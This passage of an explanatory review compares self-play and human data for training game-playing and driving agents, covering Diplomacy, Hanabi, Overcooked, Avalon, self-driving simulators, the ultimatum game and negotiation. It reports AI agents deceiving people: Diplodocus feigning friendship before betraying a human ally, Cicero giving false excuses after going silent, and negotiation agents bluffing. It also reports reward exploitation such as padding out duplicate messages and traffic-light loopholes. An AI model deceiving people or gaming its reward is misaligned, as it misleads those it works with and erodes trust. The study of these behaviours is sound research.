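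Playing alone against six copies of the same program may be hard for anyone. Gray and colleagues had the first- and second-placed players from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, widely considered the world championship, play 35 games alone against six SearchBots, and they averaged only 5.7%. DORA's 11.0% was higher, though 35 games is a small sample. But the agent with the human start scored 36.3% in the same position, so an outnumbered agent can still do well if its play fits in with the others'.

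That agent's score when playing with SearchBot also fell during training, from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Training would normally improve weak play, so the agent seems to have drifted away from human conventions. Even to get these scores, the researchers had to keep using the original imitation network to propose orders during training. When they let self-play update the proposals as well, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5% instead of 34.3%.

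### Diplodocus: a penalty for unusual play

Starting from human games therefore isn't enough to keep an agent compatible with people. Another option is to train a best response to networks that imitate humans. BRBot learned this way, in games where the other six players were such networks. But these networks blunder more often than the people they copy, and an agent can learn to rely on the blunders.

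Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the self-play but added a penalty for moving away from human play. Their agent, Diplodocus, looks for the strategy π that maximizes

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ), where D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

Here u(π) is the expected score and τ is a fixed imitation policy. The divergence D is zero if the agent chooses each move as often as the imitation policy does, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If we ignore a temperature term that the search also uses, the solution gives each move a probability proportional to

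τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

So a move's probability depends on how often people choose it and how good it is. Suppose one move is worth 0.5 and people choose it 90% of the time, while another is worth 0.6 and people choose it 10% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better move are (0.1/0.9) × e¹, or about 0.30 to 1, so the agent plays it about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × e¹⁰, or about 2,450 to 1, so the agent plays it more than 99.9% of the time.

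With the larger λ, the agent should not always play the better move. Doing so would incur a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, leaving 0.37, whereas copying people incurs no penalty and is worth 0.51.

Diplodocus uses different values of λ for itself and for the other players. To predict the other players' moves, it uses a mixture of values between 0.0001 and 0.1, as if some of them stick to human habits and others look for the best move. After the first turn it uses 0.0001 for its own orders, so it plays almost purely for score against opponents it predicts will behave like people. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with the values 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

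### The tournament

The researchers then organised 200 games with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one agent. The humans knew that one player was an AI, but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them an hourly wage regardless of their results. The rankings below cover the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games.

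| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to show conclusively that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Games among AI agents are more informative for the comparison with BRBot. In those games, Diplodocus-High averaged 28% and BRBot 18%, each with a standard error of one point.

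Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent, although one also called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". They had a low opinion of DORA. One said that it failed to allow for vindictiveness and, as Turkey, kept expecting Russia not to attack. Another said that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. These are failures to predict people, but the same expert said that DORA made easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone, so incompatible conventions probably don't explain all of its poor result.

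### What the human games supplied

DORA always had the right objective, since a computer can count supply centres with seven players as easily as with two. Human data was needed because success depended on the other players, and DORA couldn't discover by playing itself which of many workable forms of cooperation six humans would expect. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play alone can't guarantee good results in such games, even with infinite computing power and memory.

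The number of players doesn't explain the difference by itself either, since Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without learning from human games. The difference depends on whether a player needs help from the others. A self-taught agent can therefore lack information it needs to win, even when the rules fully determine who wins.

For Diplomacy without conversation, we can estimate how much a ban on human data would weaken a player. DORA scored 13%, which is about half of Diplodocus's score but close to an equal share in a field of human players. A developer who excluded human data would therefore get a mediocre player. This estimate is rough because Diplodocus also used a newer planning method.

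The human data also made the agents better at taking advantage of people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a later Diplomacy agent. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home supply centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets, which were less of a threat to him, and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. This is one player's memory of one game, but it illustrates the problem Kumar and Garrabrant describe. An agent that has learned which moves people read as friendly can use them to form an alliance or to set up a betrayal.

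### Adding conversation

The case for human data is much stronger when an agent has to converse. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to communicate only by playing copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game and negotiates in English. It combines a language model with strategic planning, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) says it competed successfully against people. Its developers tied its messages to its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. Zijlstra, who helped develop it, says this was for strategic reasons, since players who often lie soon lose everyone's trust.

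According to Zijlstra's account in Dharna and colleagues, when Cicero planned to attack an ally, it generated possible messages that were honest about its plan. A filter rejected them all because they would hurt its position, so Cicero said nothing. On the next turn, it would quite often apologise and claim that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from its training data, in which people often say something similar after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, at least the first time with any one player. The honesty restriction covered Cicero's plans for the coming turn, so it didn't block a false excuse about the past. In this case, human data seems to have given Cicero both the language it needed to cooperate and this false excuse.

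More recent agents use general-purpose language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Even *DipLLM*, a 2025 agent for the version without conversation, is built on Meta's Llama 3. Most such models were poor at the game in early 2025. Of those tested in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal version with a single player. Later that year, *Democratizing Diplomacy* introduced software that lets any language model play the full game with conversation. It reports that models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, could play complete games through to a win for about $1 a game.

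We can learn from these agents what happens when further training no longer holds a model to its original behaviour, but not how well a system would do without human data. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-235B on the full game. The model gained a point for each supply centre it captured, lost one for each it gave up, and earned 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were planning their moves. They left out the usual penalty for diverging from the original model, a penalty similar to the λ term in Diplodocus.

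One of the two training runs stopped improving, apparently because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. In the successful run, the model increasingly adopted Napoleon's manner, including royal titles. It also sent duplicate messages, unsurprisingly, since it earned points for each message. More oddly, it began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no points.

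Some of what it learned was useful. When Yan and colleagues described ten of the behaviours in the instructions for an untrained copy of the model, its average score over ten games was 14.2% higher than a baseline's over another ten. But the other players were AI agents too, so it is unclear how human allies would respond to a self-declared emperor. The researchers also didn't train a version with the penalty, so nobody can say with confidence that leaving it out caused the imperial style.

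## Hanabi, Overcooked and driving: cooperating with strangers

DORA did badly at seven-player Diplomacy largely because it had learned conventions that the other players didn't share. Human games can teach a system the players' conventions, as they did for Diplodocus. A developer who won't use human data could instead train a system to rely as little as possible on arbitrary conventions, so that it can work with unfamiliar partners.

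### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the idea with a small game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program that practises with a copy of itself settles on one of the 1-point levers and gets a perfect score. A second program, trained separately in the same way, also settles on a 1-point lever but has no reason to pick the same one. When the two programs play together, they match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both had chosen the 0.9-point lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

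Other-play gets programs to choose the odd lever by changing how they practise. In every training game, the software shuffles the labels of equivalent levers separately for each player. The program then looks for the strategy π that maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. If the program favours a 1-point lever, its relabelled partner pulls the same one only a ninth of the time. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same. It would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.12.

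This reasoning works between two programs that both use it. If a person pulls a 1-point lever because it is the first in the row, an other-play program paired with them scores nothing. People often coordinate by such cues, as when they guess where in New York a lost friend will be waiting. Other-play deliberately ignores these cues because their meaning comes from a shared background, so only tests with people can show whether it helps with human partners.

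### Overcooked: partners who won't give way

In the video game *Overcooked*, players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared 20 points. One of the five kitchens is a ring, where the cooks work well together if both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise.

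The self-play agents usually expected one direction of travel, and they kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, a self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for that soup while its human partner filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues compared these agents with one that had practised with a model that imitated people, trained on about eight recordings of human pairs per kitchen. They recruited 60 people online and paired each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with human data scored significantly better overall than the self-play agent and an agent trained in a population of other agents. It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the others.

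Carroll and colleagues use two examples to show why self-play works so well in chess but fails here. In a zero-sum game, a program that would score 3 against a perfect opponent scores 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a game with a shared score, the program plays for an outcome worth 8 that depends on its partner's best reply, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. A partner's mistakes can lower the program's score, so the minimax guarantee has no equivalent in cooperation.

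The human-data agent's advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents. The human-data agent had practised with an imitation policy, whose erratic play may also have exposed it to a wider range of situations, but they thought this variety was unlikely to matter more than the policy's resemblance to humans.

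### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that variety could do most of the work. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. This gives 96 partners, many of them clumsy.
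3. Train a new agent as the best response to this whole collection. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

In an online experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more soup than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent that had trained with an imitation of humans (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the new agent to each of the others, although its lead over the agent trained with imitated humans was only just significant (p = 0.047). The new agent used both pots about equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

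In simulated games with an imitation of a human, the new agent made 4.7 deliveries on average if it had practised only with fully trained partners, and 10.6 if it had also practised with the clumsy ones. The number of partners mattered less. The agent made 8.4 deliveries with 4 self-play agents in the first step and 10.8 with 128.

This is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with people without learning from them, but it doesn't show that human data is useless. The human-data agent trained on only half of 25 recordings, or about 50 minutes of play at the speed used in the experiment. Some human data also influenced the new agent indirectly. Strouse and colleagues chose to start from 32 agents after testing how well versions built from different numbers of agents played with an imitation policy trained on the other half of the recordings. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a similar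 leak, in which developers pass information about people into a system by choosing between versions of it.

A later test also supports training with variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained on a range of conventions and tested, along with three others, with 25 people. In the ring kitchen, it was the only one of the four whose teams beat the average for people paired with an expert human, though the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045).

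All of these agents know the goal in advance. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows what can happen when the human wants something else. In a version of the game with tomatoes as well as onions, the human player was making tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All of its practice partners had pursued the same goal, though in different ways. Adding partners who prefer tomatoes would help, but a developer would then have to guess which preferences people might have, and that guess is a small model of humans.

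The success of Fictitious Co-Play partly supports and partly weakens the case for excluding human data. It suggests that useful cooperation may need little human data. But an agent that has practised with 96 partners has presumably learned to notice how a new partner behaves and to adjust. That ability partly substitutes for a model of humans, and a ban on human data wouldn't remove it.

### Hanabi: scores and ratings

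Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players build five piles of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three misplayed cards end the game. The maximum score is 25.

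Hints leave a lot of room for conventions. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, then paired agents that were trained separately with the same method.

| Training method | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
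| Self-play with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Plain self-play produced private codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card". Other-play relabelled the cards by swapping colours, which leaves the game unchanged. The card-prediction agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, which encouraged them to act on facts about the cards. Card prediction helped more than other-play did, and combining the two worked best.

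Other-play doesn't remove every private code. For example, an agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because swapping the colours doesn't affect this rule. The developer also has to list the relabellings by hand. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method with equivalences that a program learns, including some that aren't simple relabellings.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost 45% of games by misplaying three cards. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost 85% of games that way. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, so its score with other programs was a poor guide to its score with people.

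Pairs of humans on the website Hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). These players are not the members of that board game club, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that banning human data would lower Hanabi scores by only a point or two.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that include common human conventions. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including which agent they trusted and which they understood.

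### Interpreting a hint without a convention

A player who receives a hint has to decide how much to read into it. Suppose a partner points out a green card, and green cards are playable 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(playable | hint) = P(hint | playable) × P(playable) / P(hint).

If the two players have agreed to point out only playable cards, the hinted card is certain to be playable. If the partner gives hints at random, the hint is equally likely whether or not the card is playable, so the probability stays at 30%. The player still knows that the card is green, because the rules require hints to be true.

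Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train agents to treat all past moves as random but to expect sensible moves from now on. Treating past moves as random prevents private codes. Expecting sensible moves makes hints worthwhile, since an agent would have no reason to use a token to inform a partner it expected to play at random. Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has only one solution for a fixed starting assumption and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents. Copies of the agent averaged 20.92 points out of 25 together without any conventions, so conventions seem to be worth only three or four points to strong programs.

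Developers can repeat the procedure. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, which lets it draw modest conclusions, such as that a partner who passes up a good-looking move probably knows of a problem with it. Level-1 agents cooperated better with a program that imitates human players than agents from any earlier method had, and higher-level agents did better still.

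In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents on 241 people, who each played four games with one agent and four with another. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The other-play agent was again unpopular, but this time SmartBot's ratings were about as low. Siu and colleagues conclude that people can prefer a self-taught teammate to a hand-written one. So, at least in Hanabi, developers don't need human data to make an agent that people like to play with.

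The team's score was only weakly related to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.20 once Siu and colleagues left out an agent that moved at random. Players also objected to obvious blunders. They could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card were for cards that could be identified as unplayable from information the agent already had.

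More recent experiments don't always test self-taught agents. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study with 94 people and two agents. One agent followed rules derived from human play, and the other had learned by playing with the first.

### Avalon: finding the spies

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a party game about suspicion, so it seems hard for a program trained without human data. In the five-player version, two players are spies who know each other's identity, and most of the others don't know whom to trust. The players vote on who goes on each mission, and the spies can sabotage the missions.

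Serrino and colleagues built DeepRole for this game (*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, 2019). According to *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (2022), they used only general learning techniques and say that the program has no built-in knowledge of the game. DeepRole combines counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind the poker programs, with logical deduction. For instance, if A and B go on a mission and somebody sabotages it, at least one of them is a spy, which leaves seven of the ten possible pairs of spies. Serrino and colleagues report that DeepRole did better than humans in games with human Avalon players.

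DeepRole is the strongest counterexample to the idea that self-play fails whenever a program needs human teammates. Avalon differs from Diplomacy in ways that probably helped DeepRole. The rules fix each player's side for the whole game, so players don't have to win anyone over as an ally. Players can also interpret the evidence from votes and sabotaged missions without knowing a group's customs. But DeepRole doesn't talk, and Serrino and colleagues leave language for future work, so its success is weak evidence about the arguing and lying that make the game fun for people.

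### Driving without human drivers

Most driving is cooperation with strangers, since almost all drivers want to avoid a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow, a simulator in which a driving policy learns entirely from self-play. Training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. They also found its driving realistic compared with human driving.

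The traffic it practised in was much less realistic in some respects. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all moved according to the same equations. The paper describes a system that gives each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving, still without human recordings. Gigaflow's maps were also synthetic, according to *TerraZero* (2026).

A self-taught driver learns to avoid collisions because they are bad for everyone, but it has no such reason to stop at a stop sign when the junction is empty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a map of a real city. These fell short of Gigaflow's results, partly because the cars exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Developers have to write such norms into the reward. *Beyond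 Self-Play and Scale* compares a simple reward, which covers reaching the destination, colliding and leaving the road, with a fuller one that also covers comfort and keeping to the lane. Each added term is a small piece of human knowledge, even if the system never sees a human drive.

Variety matters in driving, as it did in Overcooked. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that policies trained by ordinary self-play, even for 100 billion steps, still drove differently among copies of themselves than among cars following a simple standard formula. Gigaflow reduces this problem by varying the weights in the reward, so a single policy learns to drive in many styles and share the road with all of them.

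Some researchers add human data to keep self-taught cars predictable. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that cars trained only for reward may behave in ways that people don't expect and can't safely coordinate with. An earlier method, Human-Regularized PPO, uses a small amount of recorded driving to keep the policy close to human habits, much as Diplodocus's penalty does in Diplomacy. *SPACeR* instead rewards a car for behaving as a large reference model would, and reports results competitive with the best imitation policies. *TerraZero* argues that penalties for unusual driving limit a car to what recorded drivers happened to do, so self-play can't find anything better.

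Few of these tests involve people who can react, so it is hard to tell how much safety the human data adds. A car replayed from a recording repeats what its driver did, so an odd manoeuvre by the self-taught car can't confuse or annoy anyone. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned in simulation also works with real camera images, but this mainly tests how well the system sees the road.

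### What made these cases easier

Nearly all of this success depends on information that people and programs get from the same source. A green card in Hanabi is green whatever the players' customs, a blocked corridor in Overcooked blocks both cooks, and two cars can't occupy the same space. A program can learn all this from a simulator. Developers had to add a reason to follow human customs, such as stopping at stop signs, when the simulator didn't contain one.

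The human partners also wanted the program to succeed. In Overcooked, people worked around programs that didn't adapt to them, and in the 2021 Hanabi experiment their scores improved as they played more games. So some of the cooperation in these experiments came from the humans. The spoiled tomato soup is a mild example of what happens when a program is wrong about what its partner wants.

The lever game shows how much human data can help without these advantages. Suppose all ten levers give the same reward, and 40% of people pull the one on the far left. A program that knows this can pull that lever too and average 0.4 points with a human partner. A program that knows nothing about people can only guess, and will average 0.1 however much it practices with copies of itself. Words are arbitrary in the same way, since nothing about a dog implies the word "dog".

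## Bargaining: the ultimatum game and negotiation in words

The people who played Hanabi and Overcooked wanted the program to do well. In a negotiation, the other side wants a deal, but on its own terms, and it can walk away. Economists study the simplest case with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. The players can't discuss the split, and the proposer can't make a second offer.

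### The textbook answer

Suppose the sum is 10 units, offers must be whole units, and both players care only about money. A responder offered 1 unit gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so they accept, as they would any larger offer. A proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9.

The game has other Nash equilibria. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, show that any split can be one. If the responder plans to reject anything below 4, the proposer can do no better than offer 4, and the responder gains nothing by changing the plan. Economists usually discard these equilibria because the threat isn't credible. A responder offered 3 would lose money by rejecting it.

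Playing for money would also push two copies of a program towards low offers, since a responder never earns anything by rejecting. They might still settle on some other split, but they can't learn from the rules which split people expect. The minimax guarantee doesn't help either, because the game isn't zero-sum and a rejection leaves both players with nothing.

### What people do

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum game experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, reports that 21 proposers, with 4 or 10 German marks to divide, offered 37% on average, and that seven of them offered half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer was 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

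Thousands of experiments have followed. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers typically offer 40–50%, responders nearly always accept such offers, and acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. Larger sums make little difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues note in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* that some Americans turned down offers of about 20% even when there was $400 to divide. Güth and Kocher report that participants who reasoned their way towards the textbook answer ended up without a deal more often than not.

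A proposer who wants to earn as much as possible needs to know A(y), the probability that a responder accepts an offer of y. With 10 units to divide, the expected income is

(10 − y) × A(y).

The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 |
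| 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

The best offer is 4. A program that follows the textbook offers 1 and would keep 9 if the offer were accepted, but it averages 1.8. More computing power wouldn't help, because the rules don't specify how often people accept each offer.

But a program may not need to know much about people to do fairly well. Always offering half earns 5.0, which is 93% of the best possible income, and a developer could write that rule by hand without collecting any data. In this example, a ban on human data would cost two thirds of the income if the developer relied on the textbook, and very little if the developer happened to know that people like equal splits. (The rule would of course be a small human model.)

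A handwritten rule is unreliable because the acceptance curve shifts. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bid for the two roles at auction, and the proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got about a third of the money. The auction changed people's idea of what was fair without changing the rules of the game that followed.

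The differences between societies are larger still. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, report ultimatum games from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with a day or two's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. Five of the groups show how little the offers reveal about the rejections:

| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
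| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

A proposer who offered a quarter would do well among the Machiguenga and much worse among the Hadza. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues connect this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

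Two features of a society, how much its people trade in markets and how much they gain from working together, jointly explained 68% of the variation in average offers. This figure is rough because there were so few societies. The players' age, sex and wealth didn't significantly predict their offers.

In every group for which Henrich and colleagues could estimate the most profitable offer, except the Hadza, the average offer was higher. A program trained to imitate these proposers would therefore offer too much to maximize its earnings. It would learn more about making money from records of which offers responders accepted.

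### Deal or No Deal

Most negotiators can also talk. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game, since reused by other researchers, in which two players negotiate in English over how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player privately knows how many points each item is worth to them, and the full set is worth 10 points to each player. After chatting, each separately enters the division they think they have agreed on. A computer can calculate the scores, but both players score zero if their entries conflict, so neither can score without the other's agreement.

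Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and adjusted it to make the messages that led to high scores more likely.

When both copies kept learning, their language drifted away from human English. We should expect this, because the score depends on who gets the hats and not on how the players talk about them. The self-play agents in Hanabi developed private codes for the same reason. Lewis and colleagues prevented the drift by freezing one copy, so it kept writing like the people in the data. They also gave the learning copy one update on human conversations after every four updates to raise its score.

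Some versions also planned ahead. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

| Agent | Score with the imitation model | Score with people | Talks with people that ended in a deal | Score with people when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
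| Imitation, then self-play | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Self-play with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Self-play did very well against the imitation model, but it lowered the average score with people, whether or not the agent planned ahead. The most aggressive agent averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person, but it did so only 57.2% of the time, so its overall average was about 4.6. The agent that only imitated people averaged 6.2 points per deal and reached a deal 76.5% of the time, for an overall average of about 4.7.

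Lewis and colleagues found that the trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand on every turn. The imitation model eventually gave in, but people often preferred to get zero points, much as players in the ultimatum game often refuse when they are offered too little. The participants believed they were negotiating with other people, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a stubborn machine.

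The agents also learned to bluff. Some pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later concede it. The people in the training data were generally honest, according to Lewis and colleagues, so the agents probably found this tactic by pursuing points. Cicero's false excuse in Diplomacy seems to have come from human data, but a system could evidently still learn to deceive people even if every lie were removed from its training data.

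### A practice partner that can say no

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that the agent fails to compromise because of its practice partner, a model that imitates human conversations. About 80% of those conversations ended in a deal, so the partner accepts almost anything. In one example, it agreed to a division that gave it 0 points out of 10. The agent therefore has little chance to learn that demands can fail. When two copies of the agent negotiated with each other, they averaged about 1 point each because both kept demanding what they wanted until time ran out.

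Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, combining two objectives with three practice partners. The selfish objective was the agent's own points. The fair objective subtracted three quarters of the gap between the players:

own points − 0.75 × |own points − partner's points|.

Under the fair objective, an agent that wins 8–2 scores 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, so it does better by splitting the points 5–5. The agent practiced with the imitation model, an agent already trained to be selfish, or one already trained to be fair. If a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got zero.

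About 100 people then negotiated with each agent. The standard agent, which was selfish and had practised with the imitation model, ended 19.8% of its conversations without a deal. The selfish agent that had practised with a selfish partner did so in 9.7%, and the three fair agents in 5–6%. People who faced the selfish agent with the selfish practice partner averaged 6.2 points, compared with 4.7 for those who faced the standard agent. That agent also scored at least as well as the standard one, but differences in the agents' own scores were not statistically significant, so the better practice partner mainly helped the humans.

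This counts against the idea that a system has to study people to learn to compromise. The selfish agent learned to give way by practising with a program that refused to, without any new human data. But the researchers had to pick the right partner, and they needed tests with people to establish which partner worked worst. A selfish agent that practised with a fair partner did worst of all, with 24.4% of its conversations ending without a deal. All six agents also started from the model that imitated human negotiators, so none had to learn English or the customs of haggling from scratch.

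### Self-play with a large language model

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) got much better results from self-play. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, in their main experiments, gave it the rules but no example games. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself. The researchers kept the conversations that scored above average, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds.

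They also varied how much each player cared about the other's points. If X is a player's own points and Y is the partner's, the player's reward is

R = X + λY.

With λ = 0, this is the original game. With λ = 1, the game is fully cooperative, since both players get the same total. With λ = −1, it is zero-sum.

| Version | Highest possible score | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
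|---|---|---|---|
| Original (λ = 0) | 10 | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 19 | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Scores with people rose about sixfold in the original game and 2.5-fold in the cooperative one. The sixfold gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model could barely finish a game. It invented items, contradicted itself and entered divisions that didn't match. In the cooperative game, people helped it, for example by telling it what to enter, so its score started at 4.6. They had less reason to help in the original game.

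The objective also changed how the model talked. Cooperative conversations grew longer during training, and the players often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them. In the original game, conversations got shorter and the vocabulary shrank.

Most of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. In the original game, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. The correlation between rounds of training and score with people fell from 0.29 to −0.04 when Liao and colleagues looked only at games with a deal. So the model learned to follow the rules and complete a negotiation, but there is no sign that it learned to bargain better with people. Even after training, only 49% of its games with people in the original version ended in a division where neither player could have scored more without lowering the other's score. Roughly another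 quarter ended in a deal that could have been better for one player without being worse for the other, and the rest ended without a deal.

In the original game, training also reduced the share of the model's messages that were false or inconsistent from 27% to 6%. This is compatible with the bluffing that Lewis and colleagues saw, because the count included impossible offers and broken agreements as well as lies about an item's value. Much of the drop may therefore come from fewer mistakes.

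Self-play failed in the zero-sum version. The model learned to enter the items that the *other* player should get. Two copies with this habit still reach a deal because their entries are compatible, but in early tests about 95% of games with people ended without one. Self-play has done best in zero-sum games, but the minimax guarantee adds little here, since any player can ensure a draw by refusing to deal.

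### Self-play from nothing, and self-play on top of human text

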